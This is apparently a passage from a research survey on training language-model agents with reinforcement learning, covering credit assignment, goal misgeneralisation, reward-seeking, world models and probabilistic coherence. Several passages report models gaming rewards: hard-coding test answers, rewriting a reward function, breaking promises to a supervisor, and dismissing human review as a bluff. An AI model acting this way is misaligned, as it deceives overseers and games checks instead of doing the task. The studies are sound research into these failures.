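But the wrong click gets nearly full credit only because the agent later corrected its mistake. *PTGPO* (2026) identifies this as a general flaw in such comparisons, which can confuse the effect of an action with the effects of later decisions. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (2026) adds that the comparisons are unreliable when few attempts pass through the same state. This is probably common in open-ended work, where two attempts seldom produce exactly the same files.

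Training with a critic worked better in a longer game. *Odysseus* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to play Super Mario Land, which takes more than 100 turns. GRPO gave limited and unstable gains, even when the reward arrived at every turn. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an older method that uses a critic, gave much larger and steadier gains. The critic was a small image-recognition network, which took much less computing power to train than the second large model that is usually used. After training on several levels, the model got about six times as far as before, and about five times as far as OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

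But the game rewarded forward movement, so it didn't test learning from a single late reward. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that critics' value estimates are badly biased when tasks are long and rewards rare. In a toy experiment in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), a model got a reward only if it produced an entire sequence correctly. In one comparison, a model trained with PPO got 12% of sequences wrong at length seven and 91% wrong at length nine, and it learned almost nothing at length ten.

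Designers can shorten the delay by adding rewards along the way, such as 0.1 for each backup. The agent is then rewarded as soon as it makes a backup, but it can earn 5 by making fifty backups and never moving the records, more than the 1.1 it would earn by making one backup and finishing the job. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often combine what people want for its own sake with what they believe will lead to it.

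### Earning reward and pursuing it

In the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that even if training finds policies with a high return, it doesn't follow that the trained agent represents the return and chooses its actions to maximise it.

Turner argues that a training update strengthens whatever computations led to the reward. If a robot gets a reward for putting trash in a bin, it was probably responding to trash and bins, so those responses grow stronger. The robot may later learn that a person issues the reward by pressing a button. But on this account it has no reason to seize the button, because training has never strengthened a desire for button presses.

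Turner argues that when training selects for high reward, it selects just as strongly for anything that always goes along with reward. If the robot's bin is the only red object in the room, selecting for reward also selects for approaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive success, but most people don't make that their main aim.

Small game-playing agents have learned to pursue a substitute for the goal they were rewarded for. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a coin worth 10 points always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agents still dodged enemies and obstacles competently, but they usually ignored the coin and ran to the end. This is called goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its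 skills in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. The critic, which estimates future reward, and the policy, which chooses actions, learned different substitutes for the coin, so the values a critic assigns don't reliably show what the agent pursues.

Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere in the level. Maximising expected return doesn't guarantee that agents will learn to find the coin. If it is out of place in one training level in a thousand, an agent that always runs right loses at most a thousandth of the available reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) therefore trains agents to minimise their worst regret over all levels,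 so that failures in rare levels still affect training. This made the wrong goals less common but did not eliminate them.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 small agents to find a coloured shape in a maze. Most were trained first on one shape and then on another. The researchers then tested the agents in mazes containing two objects, using 276 pairings. They fitted a single score per object to some of the pairings, and in 90% of the others these scores correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often. So the agents had fairly coherent preferences about choices that training had never rewarded. Goals from the first stage of training also persisted after the second.

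### Agents that know about reward

The agents in those experiments learned only from their games, whereas a language model is trained on text about reinforcement learning before it undergoes any. This undermines one of Turner's original arguments, that an agent would form other goals before it could think about reward. Turner withdrew that argument in a follow-up post, *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, and now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022.

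The post still defends the main claim. Models often exploit loopholes, such as by writing a test's expected answers into a program, but that is a way to pass the test and doesn't show that they care about the reward signal. In an Anthropic experiment that nudged Claude towards rewriting its own reward function, the model did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. A commenter on the post took the middle position that OpenAI's o3 wants to "solve the task", in a sense closer to what earns reward than to what people intend.

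Another objection is that reward is the optimization target for a broad range of algorithms, a view that *When is reward ever the optimization target?* attributes to the writer Gwern. AlphaZero, for instance, searches through possible moves for those that lead to a win. Turner's essay was about policy-gradient methods without such a search, such as PPO and GRPO. But a language model trained with these methods can still plan in its written reasoning, so the type of algorithm doesn't settle whether reward is the target.

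In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested how a model behaves when its beliefs about reward change. They used versions of o3 saved during its reinforcement learning, without safety training. They trained one copy of each version on thousands of invented documents in which the automatic grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy on documents that swapped the two preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and could finish its programming task only by breaking that promise.

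A version of the agent from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. An earlier version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The late version usually gave up on the task when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty, so a drive to solve the task can't fully explain the broken promises. In tests of coding style, the grader's influence also grew during training, while the balance between users, leadership and European law hardly changed.

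This is fairly strong evidence that training can make an agent's behaviour depend on its beliefs about reward, though it comes from one training run and mostly short tasks. Højmark and colleagues cite related evidence from a newer model, Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. Anthropic found that the model has an internal representation of the grader, and that steering the model against this representation changes its behaviour and lowers its reward in training.

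An agent whose behaviour depends on reward does not necessarily maximise expected reward. Højmark and colleagues changed which behaviour earned reward, but not the size or probability of the reward. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes an experiment that varied the probability of a compliance check. The instructions called for one answer, a hint about reward pointed to another, and the prompt gave the percentage of responses that would be checked. The late version of o3 responded somewhat to this percentage, but it sometimes followed the hint even when it was almost certain to be caught. It may have failed to weigh the probability, or it may not have believed the threat. In a variant that threatened human review, the model sometimes reasoned that the threat was a bluff. The released o3, which had also had safety training, followed the hint less often.

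There is also evidence that agents have no single stable goal of any kind. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave models the same tasks many times and measured how much of their error was consistent across attempts. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the less consistent their errors were. An agent that steadily pursues the wrong goal should fail in much the same way each time. However, the models date from 2025, and an agent with a stable goal that makes random mistakes would also produce inconsistent errors.

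### The training discount and the agent's patience

If reward need not become the agent's goal, the agent also need not value delayed rewards according to the discount factor used in training. The discount is often just a tool for credit assignment, as on the shopping site, where it ranked one click above another. Researchers set it to whatever works. *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (2026) uses 0.95 per step for Feng and colleagues' method on household tasks of up to 50 steps, while *PTGPO* presents its method without discounting. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discounts the return it assigns to each step, but gives the undiscounted reward as the objective.

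If an agent applied a discount factor of 0.95 per step in its own decisions, it would value success 200 steps away at 0.000035 of its face value. It should then abandon the database task at the start for almost any immediate reward. Training gives an agent little reason to become this impatient. In a pass-or-fail task, discounting mainly favours finishing sooner, and an agent can learn to work quickly without becoming impatient in other choices. A training set of such tasks contains no choice like the one between $100 now and a likely $250 in ten weeks. Patient and impatient agents would therefore behave alike in training, as did agents that sought the coin and agents that sought the end of the level. The model's patience may depend more on what it learned from human writing, and only direct measurement can show how patient it is.

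Langosco and colleagues describe an agent that acted against the discounting used in its training. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where opening a chest earned a reward and used up a key. When the researchers put it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it often collected every key before opening the remaining chests. The spare keys were useless, and fetching them delayed the reward, which lowered the discounted return.

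The length of training episodes doesn't determine an agent's horizon either. Training can't reward a sacrifice whose benefits come only after the episode ends, so it creates no direct pressure to value later events. But it removes concern for those events only where that concern reduces reward within the episode. An agent with the goal of gaining influence after training might seek high scores to achieve it, and would then behave much like an agent whose only goal was the current score.

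Participants in the discussion of the toy environment disagreed about which of these o3 resembled before its safety training. One argued that an agent with long-term plans would not give itself away with such a crude trick. A researcher behind the experiment replied that the model might correctly expect little punishment for being caught, and concluded that "we can't tell what it is". The same researcher thought the model was unlikely to have a coherent long-term plan, because it was not capable of long tasks.

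## What a capable agent must know about its environment

An agent's success at long tasks shows that it knows something about its environment, but reveals little about what it wants. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any agent that achieves a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned how its environment responds to its actions. An observer can recover this knowledge, as transition probabilities, by giving the agent goals and watching what it does first.

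The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model, because the world is its own best model. Many later agents worked well without an explicit world model. According to the theorem, such an agent has an implicit one if it is sufficiently general.

### Reading a probability from a choice

The environment in the theorem is a controlled Markov process, a Markov decision process without the reward and the discount factor. It has a finite number of states, at least two actions and transition probabilities that never change. The agent can reach any state from any other, and it always sees which state it is in.

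The agent receives goals instead of rewards. A simple goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or at any later time. A longer goal is a series of n simple goals in a fixed order, where n is its depth. Goals can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

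An agent has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the highest achievable probability. If the best possible robot would succeed at a goal 80% of the time, a robot with a δ of 0.1 succeeds at least 72% of the time.

To choose well between the repair and the engineer, the robot needs some idea of how likely each is to work. The proof uses either-or goals in which the right choice depends on a single transition probability. Suppose an agent can restart a faulty server, and each restart works with probability p. The agent can achieve its goal in either of two ways:

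- Press button A, then restart the server 25 times with at most k successes.
- Press button B, then restart the server 25 times with more than k successes.

The agent can't influence whether a restart works, so its only decision is which button to press. If p is 0.5, the chances are as follows.

| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k successes | Button that an agent with δ = 0.1 must press |
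|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.79 | B |
| 11 | 0.35 | 0.65 | B |
| 12 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Either |
| 13 | 0.65 | 0.35 | A |
| 14 | 0.79 | 0.21 | A |

The observer tries one value of k after another and notes where the agent switches from B to A. Here the switch comes at 12 or 13, so the observer estimates p as 12/25 (0.48) or 13/25 (0.52). If restarts worked 80% of the time, the switch would come at about 20. The agent never has to state a probability. The observer gets a complete model of the environment by repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome.

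### How accurate the model must be

Theorem 1 limits the error of the estimate p̂:

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Each restart counts as two sub-goals, one for the attempt and one for its outcome, and the button adds one more, so the goal with 25 restarts has a depth of 51. With p at 0.5 and δ at 0.1, the error is at most √(0.5/45), or about 0.105. With 100 restarts the depth is 201, and the error is at most √(0.5/180), or about 0.053. The actual error can be well below these limits, as in the table, where the estimate was off by only 0.02.

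Greater depth can make up for a high failure rate. An agent with a δ of 0.9 may have only a tenth of the best achievable chance of success. At depth 201, the limit on the error is 0.158, but if the agent maintains this performance to depth 1,801, the limit falls to 0.053 again.

Rare events are an exception. If p is 0.01, the limit at depth 201 with a δ of 0.1 is about 0.0105, which is larger than p itself. A capable agent may therefore treat a one-in-a-hundred event as impossible. That could be a serious mistake for an agent that maximises expected utility, because a 1% chance of losing $20,000 is an expected loss of $200. The theorem covers only how often the agent achieves its goals, not how much is at stake.

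Theorem 2 is about agents that are optimal for every goal they must meet at the next step, with no guarantee of competence beyond that. An observer can't narrow down any transition probability from such an agent's choices. Suppose two buttons are equally likely to open a door. Pressing either one is optimal whether the chance is 1% or 99%, so the agent can choose perfectly without knowing the chance. Success at any number of one-step tasks therefore doesn't prove that an agent has a world model.

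Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of their procedure on imperfect agents, in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents had learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random wandering. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply, but the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities fairly well. For the agents with the most experience, the average error was 0.066 with goals of depth 10 and 0.031 with goals of depth 200. Deeper goals brought no further improvement, presumably because the remaining error came from the agents themselves. For the agents with the least experience, the error stayed at about 0.16 even with much deeper goals.

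These agents planned with an explicit model that they had learned, although the procedure had no access to that model. The experiment therefore shows that an agent's choices can reveal a model already known to exist. It doesn't test whether an agent built without a model, such as a language-model agent, acquires one.

### Knowledge without planning or preferences

The theorem shows that the policy contains the information, but not whether the agent uses it to plan by evaluating possible futures. A lookup table that lists the right button for each k contains the server's success rate just as a planner does, but it fails the process standard.

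The theorem doesn't require rational preferences either. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent is competent, not that it satisfies axioms like Savage's. A coherent agent can have inaccurate probabilities, but competence limits how far the recovered probabilities can be from the real ones. The procedure reveals nothing about the agent's utilities, however, because the agent is given its goals. An agent could press the right button every time and still have cyclic preferences between suppliers.

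The assumptions about the environment exclude much ordinary work. Prices and websites change, so transition probabilities do too. An agent that deletes its only copy of a database can't return to its earlier state. Much of what matters to an agent is also usually hidden from it.

The theorem also doesn't show that any existing agent is competent enough for it to apply. The proof needs only a small set of either-or goals, but a good programming agent may still be bad at choosing between bets on server restarts. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) proves the narrower result that an agent that can achieve a limited set of intended outcomes has a partial world model covering the actions relevant to those outcomes. This probably better describes current agents, which may know a lot about compilers and little about shipping times.

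### Hidden states and memory

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, as language models usually do. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between buttons A and B has at least half the best achievable chance of success, but its choice reveals nothing about the environment, so the proof requires a δ below 0.5. The guarantee is also weaker than for agents that don't randomise. With p at 0.5 and δ at 0.1, the error at depth 201 is at most about 0.079, compared with 0.053.

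Cifuentes also covers hidden states, but the goals are still about the true states, even if the agent can't see them, and they have no deadline. After pressing a button, the agent can do no better than act at random until it happens to have restarted the server 25 times, perhaps without ever noticing. Only the choice of button requires any knowledge. If the goals were about what the agent observes, an agent that always saw the same thing could be optimal without knowing anything about its environment. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if slow success counted for less, as it does in most real tasks.

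*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) uses goals about observations instead. The agent bets on whether it will observe some event after a fixed series of actions, such as a confirmation message after it submits a form. Nayebi assumes only that the agent's regret is low on average, where regret is how far its chance of winning falls short of the best achievable chance, as a fraction of that best chance. If the average regret is 5%, the probability that the agent faces a bet in which one side has at least a 75% chance of winning and picks the other side is at most 7.5%.

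Such bets show only whether the agent treats an event as more or less likely than not, because the right bet is the same at 60% as at 90%. To recover the actual probability, Nayebi makes the agent choose between betting on the event and entering lotteries with known chances, like the coin tosses in Savage's theory.

Hidden states also make memory necessary. Two histories can end with the same observation but require opposite bets. An agent whose memory doesn't distinguish them has to bet the same way in both cases, so it will do badly in at least one.

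*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for actions and illustrates it with small agents. Each agent walks down a corridor to a fork and has to reach either the upper or the lower end. In some episodes the "up" and "down" commands are swapped, and the agent can find this out only by trying them. An agent that always picked the same command at the fork would succeed half the time. Agents without memory succeeded only 19% of the time, because they often dithered at the fork. Agents with a record of their last few steps succeeded 88% of the time.

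The researchers also trained a simple classifier to tell from an agent's internal state whether the commands were swapped. When an agent first reached the fork, the classifier did no better than chance. Once an agent with memory had gone into one arm and come back, the classifier was right at least 97% of the time.

If the harness of a language-model agent shortens the record and drops the only message showing that a customer is unreliable, the agent may no longer be able to act on that fact, however well it was trained. Similarly, an agent that has to infer hidden market conditions from past sales may be unable to do so if its record no longer includes the relevant sales.

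### A map inside a language model

Researchers can also look for an agent's knowledge directly. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) describes mixed evidence from earlier work. Language models appear to form internal representations of meaning and update them during a dialogue, but networks of the same type also tend to learn shortcuts in logic problems.

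*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's internal map with its behaviour. The model, GPT-OSS-20B, is a fairly small one from OpenAI with public weights. It had to reach a goal in a grid by the shortest route, one move at a time. The prompt showed the whole grid as text, including the walls. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 cells, and from open floors to mazes.

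The share of optimal moves fell from 97% on the smallest grids to 79% on the largest. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model based its moves on the layout rather than favoring one direction, such as right.

When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. But when the researchers removed the door, the agent still picked up the key, now useless, in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. The researchers suggest the agent had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The maze agents that Langosco and colleagues trained also collected keys they didn't need.

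To find the model's map, Arghal and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts something from a network's internal activity. The probe used the activity at the end of the prompt, before the model began to reason, to predict what was in each cell, and was right for roughly 70% of cells. Its best guesses for the positions of the agent and the goal were less than two cells off on average, even on the largest grids, but it often missed walls. The same kind of probe's accuracy fell from 75% to 60% after the model had reasoned.

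The researchers then worked out which moves would be optimal if the decoded map were correct. About 83% of the agent's moves were optimal on that map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 58% were optimal on the decoded map. In those cases, the agent may have been pursuing the goal sensibly with an imprecise map.

Some of these matches must be coincidence, because two of the four possible moves are often equally good. The agent's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better than the decoded map (about 87% against 83%), so the model probably used information that the probe missed. This is unsurprising, since the whole grid is in the prompt.

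For a more direct test, the researchers copied in internal activity from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else, then checked whether the agent moved differently. Replacing the activity in a single layer of the network didn't change the move in any of 456 attempts. The move changed only when they replaced the activity in all layers at once, and only at the tokens describing the grid or the token just before the answer. The probe had read the map from other tokens, so this doesn't show that the decoded map guides the agent.

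Another probe predicted the agent's next ten moves at once. It got the first move right 66% of the time using activity from after the reasoning, compared with 41.5% using activity from before it and 25% for random guesses. For the first five moves together, it did better with activity from before the reasoning, but was right only 7% of the time. Random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time, but that is easy to beat because routes often continue in a straight line. The model's activity therefore held some information about the route beyond the next move, but not much that the probe could read.

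Arghal and colleagues had also planned to use grids in which the agent could see only nearby cells and those it had already seen. They abandoned this because GPT-OSS-20B retraced its steps, ran into walls and headed for known dead ends. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, didn't run into walls but made the other two mistakes. Success required memory of earlier moves, and the models had a full record of them, but they made little use of it and reasoned almost entirely about the next step.

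## Probabilities, and whether actions follow them

An agent that sees only part of its environment has to act on probabilities. Language models will state a probability for almost anything if asked. But that probability can contradict the model's other answers or stay the same when new evidence should change it, and the agent may not use it when choosing what to do.

### Making a sure profit from a forecaster

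Suppose a model gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.6 and, in a separate conversation, gives no rain a probability of 0.5. If it must trade at those odds, it will pay $0.60 for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and $0.50 for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. A trader who sells it both tickets collects $1.10, pays out $1 on the winning ticket, and keeps $0.10 whatever the weather. If the two probabilities summed to 0.9, the trader would profit by buying both tickets from the model instead. A set of bets that guarantees someone a loss is called a Dutch book.

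According to a theorem by Bruno de Finetti, as Andrews states it, no Dutch book exists against a finite set of stated probabilities if and only if some probability distribution agrees with all of them. If the model had given consistent probabilities, such as 0.6 and 0.4, each ticket would cost exactly its average payout by the model's own figures. Any combination of bets would then have an average profit of zero, so it couldn't make money in both kinds of weather. The converse is more useful to a tester, because it means that inconsistent probabilities always allow some profitable set of bets, even when the inconsistency is hard to spot among many answers.

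Andrews proposes measuring incoherence by the largest guaranteed profit when the tickets have a total face value of $1. In the rain example, the trader does best with half a ticket of each kind and makes five cents. A computer can find the best bets quickly when there are few possible outcomes, but 20 unrelated yes-or-no events have more than a million combined outcomes.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested models on forecasts of real events. They put logically related questions to a model one at a time and checked the answers against ten rules. Among them were these:

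- Negation. The probabilities of an event and of its opposite should sum to 1.
- Paraphrase. The same question in other words should get the same answer.
- Consequence. If one event implies another, the second should be at least as probable.
- Conditional probability. A model that gives a party a 0.5 chance of winning an election, and a 0.4 chance of raising taxes if it wins, should give 0.2 to its doing both.

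The researchers also used a trader's guaranteed profit as their measure, but in a market where prices move as the trader buys and sells. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 for an event and its opposite allow a profit of about 0.01 in this market, and the researchers counted any profit of 0.01 or more as a failure. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 also sum to 0.1 away from 1, but they allow a profit of about 0.057. The larger figure seems right, since a probability of 0.89 implies an 11% chance of the opposite, which calls for very different decisions than a 1% chance.

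OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, failed the negation check in 58% of cases on questions from forecasting websites and in 52% on questions based on news articles. It failed the paraphrase check about as often. It failed the consequence check less often, in 27% and 18% of cases respectively.

Models with more consistent forecasts also tended to have more accurate ones. The researchers measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Violations of the conditional-probability rule had a correlation of 0.92 with this score on the website questions and 0.71 on the news questions. For violations of the negation rule, the correlation was 0.60 on the website questions and −0.36 on the news questions. Better models are probably better at both consistency and accuracy, which would explain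 part of the link.

Making a model's forecasts more consistent did not reliably make them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues wrote a program that asked GPT-4o mini related questions and adjusted its forecasts to fit together better. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent under the rules the program used, but not reliably under other rules. A forecaster can pass the negation and paraphrase checks by answering 50% to every question.

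Training has had broader effects on consistency. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) used reinforcement learning to improve the forecasts of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, without rewarding consistency directly. On Paleka and colleagues' checks, the profit a trader could make from inconsistent forecasts fell by 15% overall, by 75% for the rule about two events both happening, and by 67% for the rule about consequences, but consistency on negation got worse. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) penalized small models during training for whatever a simulated trader could win from them. This removed the incoherence, and the models also became more accurate about facts than a comparison model. A good part of the improvement on negation remained when the researchers removed the trader and kept only the ordinary penalty for wrong answers, because a fact that settles a statement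 also settles its negation.

More recent models are still somewhat incoherent, though the incoherence can be slight. In a test from *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, answered 14 related questions about a stock's future on each of 100 occasions. The guaranteed profit averaged about 0.2% of the stake, compared with 5% in the rain example, and reached 1% on only six occasions. Rounding can't explain the incoherence, since the model gave its answers to four decimal places. Incoherence varied across the 15 models in the study.

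These losses occur only if someone makes the agent bet at its stated odds. An agent that gives rain a probability of 0.6 and no rain a probability of 0.5, then takes an umbrella, has lost nothing. In most long tasks, updating probabilities correctly as evidence comes in probably matters more than keeping them consistent.

### Learning what a traveller wants

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models update on new information, using simulated travellers. Each traveller has fixed preferences, hidden from the model, about departure time, duration, number of stops and price. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the traveller wanted. After each round, the researchers measured how often the model picked the right flight from new sets of three.

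For comparison, they wrote a program that applies Bayes' rule exactly. It starts with 624 possible travellers, all equally likely, and after each round it rules out those who would have chosen a different flight. The program was right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Guessing at random would be right 33% of the time.

Most models hardly improved after the first round. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 45% to 51%. The best of the eight, Llama 3 70B, reached 58% after five rounds, a level the program had reached after one. Human volunteers reached 47%. Neither instructing the models to reason step by step nor extending the task to 30 rounds made a meaningful difference.

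The researchers then trained three smaller models on records of the task. One version of the records showed an assistant that always knew the right flight, and the other showed the Bayesian program, including its mistakes. The table gives the percentage of correct choices after five rounds.

| Model | Before training | Trained on right answers | Trained on the program's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
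| Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 61 | 76 |
| Llama 3 8B | 38 | 62 | 75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 | 53 | 68 |

A model learns better from the program's guesses, even wrong ones, than from the right answers. In the first round nobody can know what the traveller wants, so the right answer looks arbitrary to a model learning to predict it. The program's guess always follows from the evidence so far, so a model that learns to reproduce it has to learn something about how evidence bears on the choice.

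The skill carried over to other tasks without further training. Gemma's accuracy rose from 37% to 66% at recommending hotels and from 54% to 73% in a shopping task with real products. With human travellers, whose choices didn't always match their stated preferences, the Bayesian-trained models did better than the Bayesian program.

All three trained models were small, and none had been trained to reason at length before answering. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether reasoning models would gain as much. The study shows that a language model can learn to update much better than it does by default, at least when one person's tastes stay fixed and every round gives clear feedback.

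### Choosing what to find out

The model received the travellers' choices without having to search for them. An agent looking for a fault in a computer system has to decide which log files to open, and it can open the wrong ones or misread the right ones.

In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) separated these two kinds of error with a simple game. Each of four buttons lights up red or green when pressed. One gives red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player gets between 2 and 15 presses and then has to name the 90% button. The presses themselves earn nothing. Some buttons are unavailable in some rounds, so a player that keeps pressing a favourite sometimes has to choose another.

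Each button starts with a 0.25 probability of being the odd one. If the player presses A and sees red, Bayes' rule raises A's probability to 0.375, and a second red raises it to 0.52. A green on the first press would instead lower it to about 0.06. The best policy is to always press the available button most likely to be the odd one, then name the most likely button at the end. This succeeds in 67.8% of games.

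To measure the two kinds of error, the researchers calculated how often a perfect reasoner would have named the right button given the player's actual presses. Suppose this figure is 62% and the player succeeds in 50% of games. Then poor presses account for 5.8 points of the shortfall from 67.8% (67.8 − 62), and poor conclusions account for the other 12 (62 − 50).

Eight models played with and without extended reasoning. Extended reasoning reduced the loss from poor conclusions by 10.9 points on average, and the loss from poor presses by only 3.0. With it, several models drew conclusions at least as well as the human players. But every model chose its presses worse than people did, and the difference was significant in all but one of the conditions tested. The best models and the human players both succeeded in about 61% of games.

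Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 pressed buttons almost regardless of what it had seen. In 15-round games, the button it finally named had an average probability of only 52% by Bayes' rule, compared with 80% when it used extended reasoning.

A lack of thinking time doesn't easily explain the poor presses, since GPT-OSS-20B wrote more text when choosing a press than when naming a button. A player also doesn't need to look ahead to follow the best policy, though it might need to do so to discover it. Another possible explanation is that the training data, both human writing and problems with one final answer, contains more worked examples of drawing conclusions from given facts than of deciding which facts to get.

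*Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) reports a similar weakness in an older model, Llama 3.1 70B. The model picked the most informative question 30% of the time in a puzzle about a circuit, and 0.2% of the time when it had to learn someone's taste in films. In the film task, it opened with the same pair of films in 38% of attempts. The model had no special training for either task and always gave its single most probable answer, so these figures are weak evidence about current reasoning models.

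### When an action gives away more than the number

Even an agent with well-founded probabilities might not act on the ones it states. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* inferred models' utilities from their clinical decisions, which required assuming that the models based those decisions on their stated probabilities. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, developed a way to test that assumption without knowing anything about the agent's utilities.

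Suppose a model sees the records of 100 patients and gives each of them a 30% chance of heart disease. In a separate conversation about each patient, it has to choose a diagnosis. It diagnoses heart disease in 40 of them and rules it out in the other 60. If the model has no information beyond its 30% estimate, its choice of the 40 must be unrelated to who is ill, and the disease should be about as common in both groups. Suppose instead that 20 of the 40 turn out to be ill but only 10 of the 60. The overall rate matches the model's 30% estimate, but its diagnoses separated high-risk patients from low-risk ones, so it must have used information that the estimate left out.

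The general condition is

P(ill | stated probability, action) = P(ill | stated probability)

If this fails, the stated probability can't be the belief that a rational agent is acting on. The result holds even if the agent chooses partly at random or stays close to some default behaviour, rather than maximising expected utility exactly, and even if its stated probabilities are inaccurate. But Yamin and colleagues assume that the agent's utilities depend only on its action and on whether the patient is ill. Without this assumption, any behaviour would fit, because an agent could, for example, value diagnosing people with a certain kind of heartbeat whether or not they were ill.

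A second condition is that the stated probability should guide action. As the probability of illness rises, the agent's choices should shift towards actions that are worth more when the patient is ill. The models could also decline to make a diagnosis, and the value they place on declining is unknown, so the researchers searched for any set of values that would make the choices shift in a consistent direction. They prove that such a test can establish only these two conditions. An agent that meets both behaves, on the cases tested, exactly like some near-rational agent that believes its stated probabilities, but it could still be deceiving the tester.

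The tests covered four medical problems. Two used real data, on structural heart disease and diabetes. The other two used cases generated from an expert's probability models of children with a fever and children who won't stop crying. For each problem, the researchers took 200 cases and asked the language models for every probability and decision five times. The language models were GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, all released in 2025.

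Every model failed the first condition on every problem. To see how much this mattered, the researchers used the stated probability alone to predict who was ill, then used the stated probability and the action together. The table gives the percentage by which adding the action reduced the average squared error.

| Model | Heart disease | Crying | Fever | Diabetes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
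| GPT-5, high reasoning | 9.9 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.9 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18.4 | 6.3 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22.4 | −3.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 5.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.6 | 11.1 | 5.0 | 30.1 | 15.2 |

A negative figure means that knowing the action made the predictions slightly worse. The discrepancies are small on average for the strongest models, as the researchers say, but they differ greatly between problems. For three of the four models, knowing the action added almost nothing to predictions about diabetes, but it added substantially to predictions about heart disease for all four.

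The models did better on the second condition. In 9 of the 16 combinations of model and problem, choices shifted clearly in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. Six more were compatible with this but inconclusive, and only Llama 4 Scout on the fever problem clearly violated it. So the stated probabilities are related to the decisions, but they don't capture all the information the models have.

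Some of the failures may merely reflect rounding or random variation in the stated probabilities. A model that rounds its belief to the nearest ten percent would fail the first condition, because its action could still depend on the unrounded figure. So would a model whose stated probability varies at random from one conversation to the next. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, rewording the request changed the stated probability no more than repeating the same question did, but for Llama 4 Scout, rewording changed it more.

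Failing the first condition also doesn't show that a model makes bad decisions. The diagnoses contained more information about the patients than the stated probabilities did, so a doctor who looked only at the probabilities would have underestimated the model. An earlier version of the paper, titled *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, addressed whether models are rational utility maximisers with coherent beliefs and stable preferences. The current version addresses the narrower question of whether a stated probability explains a decision, which suits the evidence better.

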